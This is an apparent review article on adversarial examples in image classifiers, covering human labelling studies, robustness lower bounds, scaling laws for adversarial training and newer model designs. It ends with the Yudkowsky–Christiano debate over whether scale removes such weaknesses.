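One way to stop a network from relying on x₂ is to randomise it in the training data, so that it no longer predicts anything. With real digits, this requires knowing which properties should not matter. Tramèr and colleagues used two obvious ones, position and slant. During training, they shifted and rotated each digit slightly before attacking it with PGD. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on edits of up to 0.4 than networks trained without the shifts and rotations. Training for robustness at large budgets also became harder, as expected if some of that robustness was spurious. But the networks trained at large budgets still agreed with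 people less often than an undefended one.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on the edited digits. They produced 500 edits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They tested the networks on 100 PGD images and 100 handmade edits that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

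| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement on handmade edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image at once recovered more than half of the agreement lost in adversarial training, in exchange for about ten percentage points of accuracy under PGD. It is the best of the four options if label-changing edits make up between 43 and 90 percent of the attacks. Results fluctuated considerably during training, and the same run had earlier reached 87 percent under PGD and 76 percent on the edits, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

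The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues gave each edited digit the original image's label instead, further training reduced the standard network's clean accuracy to 7.9 percent. The original label is wrong whenever the edit changes which digit people see. This kind of training therefore needs people to check the edits, which makes it much more expensive than ordinary adversarial training.

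### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Some errors under attack are unavoidable for any classifier. Suppose a 4 and a 9 are an L2 distance of 5 apart. With a budget of 2.5, an attacker can turn both into the same image, halfway between them. The classifier can give that image only one label, so it must get either the 4 or the 9 wrong. With a smaller budget, the attacker can't turn both into the same image, and a classifier could get both right.

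The set of such collisions that forces the most errors across a collection of images gives a lower bound on the error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes this bound for two classes, using the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. It compares the bound with the performance of robustly trained networks on MNIST and other datasets. With more classes, three or more images may meet at one point, which makes the calculation much larger. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) gives faster algorithms that leave out some of these combinations. The result is still a valid lower bound, because ignoring collisions can only make it smaller.

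*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the method from error rates to other losses, including cross-entropy. If an altered image is equally likely to have come from a 4 or a 9, the best a classifier can do is give each a probability of 50 percent, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The paper computed bounds for 200 MNIST digits, 50 each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. The unavoidable loss rose with the budget under both L2 and L∞. Under L∞ it rose in steps because the distances between digits cluster around certain values, presumably another effect of the nearly black-and-white pixels. Two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so their L∞ distance is close to 1, and they can be altered into the same image only if the budget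 is at least about 0.5.

These collisions cannot explain the problem with robustness at 0.4. The network described above has a certified accuracy of 87 percent at that budget, so the unavoidable error on the MNIST test digits is at most 13 percent. But both the bounds and certified accuracy are calculated as if the original label stays correct, whatever the altered image looks like. By that standard, almost nothing prevents a classifier from being robust at 0.4, even though people read a different digit in 88 percent of the handmade edits of that size.

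## Can the same kind of change fool people?

People's answers determine what counts as an error, so a classifier should be robust to changes only up to the limit where people would change their answer. The edited digits that people relabelled gave one such limit, but those edits were based on the digits' strokes rather than on a network. They therefore don't show whether the perturbations that fool networks also affect people.

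People cannot be fooled under the definition used so far, because it treats whatever they answer as correct. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people give the unaltered image, assuming that their changes were too small to alter the true class.

Accounts of this research often conflate three claims. The first is that people can guess which wrong label a network gave an image, even though they can see that the label is wrong. The second is that a change to an image can make people choose one answer slightly more often. The third is that a change can make people misidentify the image, so that they look at a dog and report a cat.

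Four studies provide most of the evidence. Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs to people. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2018; journal version 2019) asked people to guess a machine's answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023) had people choose between two altered copies of a photograph. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) showed people images made by attacking adversarially trained networks.

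| Study | People | Viewing time | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | L∞ 0.125 |
| Zhou and Firestone | 1,800 | Until they answered | Varied; up to 14% of a digit's pixels |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 per main experiment | Until they answered | L∞ 0.008 to 0.063 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 milliseconds | L2 up to 30 |

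### Guessing the machine's answer

In eight experiments using five sets of images, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to work out its answer for each image. Some images were meaningless patterns that a network labels with high confidence, and others were altered photographs, digits and three-dimensional objects.

The digit experiment used 100 MNIST images that LeNet had mislabelled after an attack. Participants chose among the nine other digits, so they could not pick the one they read. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89 percent of participants matched the machine more often than chance, and that people matched it more often than chance on 73 percent of the images.

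These percentages can make agreement look stronger than it was, because they count anyone who did even slightly better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated average agreement instead. Participants picked the machine's label for 16 percent of the digits, compared with the 11 percent expected from random guessing. The attack also left visible clues. It changed up to 14 percent of the pixels, or about 110, whereas changing a median of nine is enough to fool the standard CNN of Schott and colleagues.

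Another experiment shows how much the counting method matters. Participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 meaningless patterns, so a random guesser would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 88 percent of participants agreed with the machine, but Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 percent of people guessing at random would also have counted as agreeing. Participants averaged about five matches, well above chance, but differed from the machine on the other 43 or so images.

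How often people agree with the network also depends on the wrong labels they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. When the wrong labels were drawn at random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time. When all four labels fitted some visible feature of the pattern, this fell to 28.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives included a table lamp and a missile. The researchers hand-picked these tempting alternatives, which was bound to lower agreement. Still, the network was more than 99 percent confident with 1,000 labels available, so it was responding to something in the patterns that people were not.

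A digit network confidently labels some meaningless images as digits. People chose the same labels slightly more often than chance when the images were regular patterns, and no more often than chance when they looked like noise.

Zhou and Firestone think participants probably did not truly recognise most of the images, and they do not claim that people misidentified them. They compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. When they asked simply "What is this?", but still showed the 48 labels, agreement hardly changed, so participants were not relying on theories about machines.

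### Nudging people's choices

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes. In one of their experiments, people saw two copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class that the photograph did not show. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Asking both questions rules out the possibility that people merely preferred the sharper or less distorted copy, because they would then choose the same copy both times.

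The perturbations came from attacks on six networks at once. When no colour value changed by more than 2 of its 255 steps, people chose the copy predicted from the attack in 52 percent of trials, where chance is 50 percent. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3 percent. These scores are equivalent to following the perturbation in 4 percent and 71 percent of trials, respectively, and guessing at random in the rest. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and averaged about six percentage points above chance across the four sizes tested, from 2 to 16 steps.

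Two other experiments, one comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, gave similar results. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, so even the 52 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the changes can influence people's choices when there is no time limit. The evidence is equally good that they rarely make people give the wrong answer when labelling a single image, even at 16 steps.

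### Misidentifying an image seen for an instant

Elsayed and colleagues' experiment came closer to fooling people. Participants saw a photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, the researchers attacked ten CNNs at once, each with an added first layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye.

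Any noise might make a briefly shown image harder to read, so the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the noise's size and texture, but it no longer lines up with the object. Between 57 and 89 percent of the time, the upright perturbations fooled two networks that the attack had not used. The flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 percent of images.

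Most participants also did worse with the upright version:

| Choice | Less accurate with upright than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 22 of 35 people |
| Spider or snake | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 23 of 32 |

Veerabadran and colleagues, who reanalysed these data, put the difference in error rates at between 4 and 9 percentage points. In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. They might, for example, have to call an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the images harder to recognise.

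This supports a limited form of the third claim, that people occasionally misidentify an image they have barely seen. Even that is uncertain, because someone who has to press one of two buttons may have seen a cat or may have seen too little and guessed. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an upright perturbation may hide the parts of an animal that help people recognize it, such as its face, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. They repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit and found error rates of 13.5 percent with upright perturbations and 8.9 percent with flipped ones. Some of the original effect may therefore come from hiding those parts.

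Elsayed and colleagues say that their perturbations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which ordinary CNNs lack, may correct the first impression if they have time to act. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable with unlimited time, but to perturbations that attacks on CNNs do not find.

### Changing what people see with a robust network

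Gaziv and colleagues obtained a far larger effect by attacking a network that was hard to fool. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially at an L2 budget of 3, then attacked it using PGD with budgets of up to 30. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

At a budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same budget, did not have this effect. Perturbations made with a standard ResNet-50 barely affected people's answers. In a control experiment in the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise of the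 same length raised the error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 percent.

At a budget of 20, the effect was about as strong after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200, so very brief viewing does not explain it. People therefore reported the wrong category, at least relative to the original photograph. This is the clearest evidence for the third claim.

But the changes were large. According to the researchers' demonstration page, the typical L2 limit in attack studies is 3 or less, and the median distance between two natural photographs is about 130. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation of length 30 is equivalent to changing every value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.08. The same average change to an MNIST digit would have a length of 2.2, which is twice the median needed to fool the standard CNN of Schott and colleagues and about what is needed to fool ABS.

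It is unclear whether changes this large fool people. If an attack paints enough of a bird into a photograph of a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable answer, and the image would be like an edited digit that people read as a new one. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as exposing "bugs" in human vision, but they showed the images for at most 800 milliseconds, so their study does not show whether people would return to the original answer after a careful look.

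If they would not, the result limits how robust a classifier can be on photographs, because one that agreed with people would keep the original label on only about 10 percent of these images.

### Do people and networks share features?

In three of the studies, the perturbations shifted people's choices towards the class an attacker had chosen. Noise that merely degraded an image would not do this, which suggests that people and networks share some features. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They also found that people preferred images made by attacking transformers to those made by attacking CNNs. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, a feature people use, but the difference in edges predicted individual choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

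Dujmović and colleagues accept that people are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that fool networks. But they argue that the effects are too small for current CNNs to count as good models of human vision, because participants' error rates in Elsayed and colleagues' study rose by less than ten percentage points, while networks mislabel such images with high confidence.

The two sides also disagree about why people miss what networks respond to. Zhou and Firestone suggest that very faint perturbations may be beyond what the eye can detect, so failing to notice them would be weak evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks use visible changes, such as a different colour or pose, and that people ignore them.

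Perturbations from a standard network barely affected people in Gaziv and colleagues' study, while Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect with much smaller changes. These results appear to conflict, but the tasks differed in sensitivity. A slight preference between two copies of an image can show up when people choose between them, without changing which of nine categories they report. The number of networks attacked may also matter. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their altered images looked less like the target class when they attacked fewer networks, which fits Menn and colleagues' finding that averaging perturbations from many networks brings out recognisable shapes.

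### Newer studies

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended this work without exactly repeating any of the four experiments. Some of it looks for shared features in the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs to build models of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Models based on adversarially trained networks matched the brain better. But the study tested changes too faint for people to notice only on the models, and how the brain responds to such changes remains unknown.

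Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, used a diffusion model to draw nearly 20,000 new handwritten digits that were ambiguous to a network or that two networks labelled differently. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80 percent of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for, though people often disagreed about which one.

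However, each image received only about six answers, so one dissenting person was enough for it to count as dividing people. The networks were also poor at predicting which digits would divide people. For one CNN, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, rising to 0.74 after the researchers trained it on human answers. The study shows that networks can help produce ambiguous handwriting, but because the digits were newly drawn, it does not show that a small change to a clear 7 would affect how people read it.

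*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that robust networks categorize images as people do. The researchers generated 1,008 images that two adversarially trained networks labeled differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each of the four networks used to make the images matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. People's choices matched the majority answer of the other participants at least 85 percent of the time.

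The four networks had to average 50 percent however human-like they were, because whenever two networks disagree and a person must side with one of them, exactly one matches the person's choice. The figures do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can carry over from a network to people even if the network and people only partly correspond. A robust network may be useful for finding changes that make a dog look more like a bird to people, as Gaziv and colleagues found, and still disagree with people about which images show a dog and which show a bird.

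## Does the weakness go away with more data, larger networks and newer designs?

Adversarial training works much less well on colour photographs than on digits, even when the attacker's budget is at most a tenth as large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results that RobustBench lists for networks under AutoAttack. The table compares the leading photograph networks with the certified digit network of Melis and colleagues. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, sorted into 100 classes.

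| Images | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 (8/255) | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.016 (4/255) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three photograph results come from networks modified after training with MeanSparse, a method Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The best figure for CIFAR-10 in 2023 was 71.1 percent. Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting.

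### From digits to photographs

Defences look stronger on MNIST digits than on photographs because most of a digit's pixels are black or white, so a simple threshold undoes much of an L∞ attack. Pixels in a photograph take every brightness in between. If the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 could push about 190 of them across a threshold at 0.5. The threshold would also destroy most of the detail in the picture. MNIST digits are also centred and nearly the same size, while a dog in a photograph can appear anywhere, in any pose and against any background.

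The attacks and adversarial training also work on photographs, and the training still needs large networks. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by much more than it does for digits. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network by 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the 98 defended networks that Bunzel examined at a perturbation size of 8/255 averaged 12 points below the best ordinary classifier, which labels 99.5 percent of the photographs correctly.

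Part of that gap exists because the defended networks use weaker designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is rougher because more than half of its comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one. The loss in accuracy has shrunk over time. Defended ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6 percent clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4 percent.

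### Scaling up adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because networks and training sets are too small. They trained WideResNets, a family of CNNs with many filters in each layer, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has far too few photographs for this, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million artificial ones per training set. During training, they attacked every image with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

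They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. With artificial images as good as real ones, the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data.

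Bartoldson and colleagues also extended the formula so that B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real photographs. They found that more realistic images lower both the floor, E, and the loss at any given size. For perfect images, E was 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another. They converted the predicted losses to accuracies and estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent.

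The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. When the images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best network would have about 9 times as many weights and train on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7 to 71.6 percent.

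A larger training run then reached 73.7 percent, a record at the time, with 93.7 percent on clean photographs. It used 500 million training images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. According to the scaling law, reaching the level of people, 90 percent, would take about 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take 25,000 of the processors AI companies were then using about 3,000 years. On average, each tenfold increase in operations would add less than two percentage points.

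The scaling law also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, so it is reliable within the range they tested. The 10^30 figure lies far outside that range. It also assumes one family of CNNs and one way of training them, and a more efficient method could make it much lower. The estimate is stronger evidence that scaling up today's method is impractical than that this level of robustness is impossible.

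### How people label the same photographs

A ceiling of 90 percent could mean the formula is wrong, or that some attacked photographs no longer match their labels. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test photographs on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions and then the originals, and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered ones.

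The three people averaged about 64 percent on the altered photographs. If they had labelled the other 7,371 test photographs correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.5 percent, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off.

The researchers counted an altered photograph as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 photographs were invalid. In 39 percent of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like a different object. The rest were too unclear to recognise. The problem that Tramèr and colleagues found on digits at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore also occurs on small photographs at 0.03.

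Removing the invalid photographs from the test raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people to 96.5 percent, leaving a gap of 17 points. Of the 2,629 photographs that fooled the network, 1,902 were still valid, so most of its failures are ordinary adversarial examples.

The close match between the two 90 percent figures may be partly a coincidence. People were about 25 percent less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals, which implies that they got between 11 and 15 percent of the originals wrong. Around a third of their errors would therefore probably have occurred without any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and many are hard to make out.

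The human score also depends on which network the attack targeted. Perturbations from robust networks affect people more, so attacks on a more robust network might produce more invalid photographs and lower the human score. There were only three labellers, which Bartoldson and colleagues describe as a limitation, and all three knew the purpose of the study.

### Vision transformers

The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are CNNs, but the most robust on ImageNet is a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer. All of these networks are robust mainly because of adversarial training. Without it, a modern design does not offer much protection. For instance, the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 lost most of their accuracy even when attacks were limited to a quarter of the usual L∞ perturbation size.

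Linsley and colleagues give the most favourable evidence for scale and newer designs. Among their 283 ImageNet networks, it took significantly larger L2 perturbations to change a transformer's label than a CNN's. The most accurate network was EVA, a very large transformer. Without any training to resist attacks, it withstood perturbations about as large as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did, and it was about 22 percent more accurate on clean photographs. However, attacks on CNNs fell more often on the parts of the photograph that people use than attacks on transformers did.

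This comparison probably overstates the benefit of scale, partly because the three-step attack was weak. EVA also takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, where the same average change per pixel has an L2 length 1.5 times as large as in a 224 by 224 image. Accuracy and perturbation size were also correlated under L∞ attacks, so image size is unlikely to explain the whole trend. But Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differ in design, training data and size at once, so their results cannot show that size alone made the difference.

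### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested a much older kind of classifier. A kernel machine compares an image x with every training image xᵢ and adds up the similarities, with a learned weight αᵢ for each:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

Each class has its own set of weights, and the class with the highest score wins. One common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

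K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 when the images are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its slope is never steeper than 0.61/σ, so a perturbation with an L2 length of a tenth of σ can change each similarity by at most 0.061. If σ is large and the weights are moderate, the scores change gradually, as they do in ABS. Very large weights would cancel this advantage.

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with fully connected networks and two CNNs, LeNet-5 and a WideResNet. They chose every model's settings by its accuracy on clean images, so they did not tune the kernel machines for robustness. The kernel machines were consistently more robust than networks without adversarial training, in some cases by 40 percentage points with all classes and by 70 points with only two. In these comparisons, the kernel machines and the networks had nearly the same accuracy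 on clean images.

On some datasets, ordinary kernel machines came close to adversarially trained networks in robustness. One test used 388 pictures from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, that every model had labelled correctly. The median L∞ change needed to fool a kernel machine was larger than the median needed to fool an adversarially trained LeNet. However, that LeNet was trained with a perturbation budget of only 8/255, about a tenth of what is usual on MNIST.

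The clearest results come from three collections of small greyscale images: clothing, Japanese characters, and a reconstructed version of MNIST. Pixel similarity predicts the class fairly well on such images but poorly on colour photographs. The results also depend on tuning, since Wang had earlier found support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel easy to fool, while Yadav and colleagues found them robust with the right settings. Their study is good evidence that a standard CNN is more fragile than the task requires, at least for simple images, but it does not offer a replacement for CNNs on photographs.

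### Vision-language models

Models that take both images and text are harder to compare, because researchers have mostly tested them in other ways. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly labelled 44 percent of the 2,629 altered photographs, compared with 64 percent for people. The attack had targeted a WideResNet, so this result measures how well the perturbations transfer to GPT-4 and is little evidence of how it would withstand a direct attack. Some of its errors were on photographs that people could not read either. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

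*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, cites work that found systematic weaknesses in newer agents built on such models. Adversarial perturbations disrupted how the agents connected words to parts of an image and how they used tools. This indicates that the problem persists in general-purpose models, but the tasks are too different to show whether these models are easier or harder to fool than a CNN of similar accuracy.

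### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

In 2018, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether enough scale would remove adversarial examples. In a comment on a summary of Christiano's research agenda, Yudkowsky said he expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but on which the function doesn't do what people intended. He cited adversarial examples as evidence and wrote that nobody could remove the squiggles "just by using more computing power in bounded in-universe amounts".

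Christiano guessed that labelling every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than labelling most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The disagreement concerned the safety of powerful AI systems as well as image classifiers. A function that judges ordinary inputs well may be unsafe as a guide for such a system. The system would search through many unusual options, much as an attacker does, and could choose one that the function wrongly rates highly, even if nobody intended an attack.

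Zack M. Davis returned to the exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) and leaned towards Christiano, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that attacks on robust networks also change what people report seeing. He took this as a sign that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better and perhaps more expensive training could remove them. He added that he was not an expert and that it might be too early to say.

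One reader replied that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms" because it teaches a network to pay less attention to particular features without changing whatever made the network prefer them. The reader added that the method needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input, and that neither is available when the attacker is a highly capable AI system. The usual assumption that nearby images share a label already fails for at least 7 percent of CIFAR-10 test photographs at a budget of 8/255, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' count of invalid images.

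Other readers of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued about scale. One pointed to a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. When an object's shape and surface texture suggest different classes, this model goes by shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. Smaller CNNs rely much more on texture. Another reader suspected that engineers had deliberately changed the training and design of such models while enlarging them, so size might not be the cause of the greater reliance on shape. These figures don't measure robustness. The first reader agreed that such models still have adversarial examples, but expected them to look less strange.

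### What the measurements support

The results on network size favour Christiano's view. On digits, adversarial training worked only once the network was large enough. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose predictably with more weights and more data. If the predicted limit of that trend is roughly right, adversarial training with unlimited resources might come close to estimated human performance on this test.

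Yudkowsky's claim, however, was about bounded amounts of computing power, and 10^30 operations is a lot for photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Success on this test would not refute him either, because the test covers only changes of up to 8/255 around ordinary photographs, but he was concerned with any misleading input that a powerful search could find. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, for example, withstood faint changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few.

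That failure also supports the complaint about symptoms, because the network had learned a threshold suited to one kind of attack. Gaziv and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with that complaint. If a network had only learned to suppress a few fragile patterns, perturbations made with it should not lead people to report a bird instead of a dog. Adversarial training on photographs seems to move a network towards the features people use, but only partly, since Reznik and colleagues found that such networks still agree with people less often than people agree with one another.
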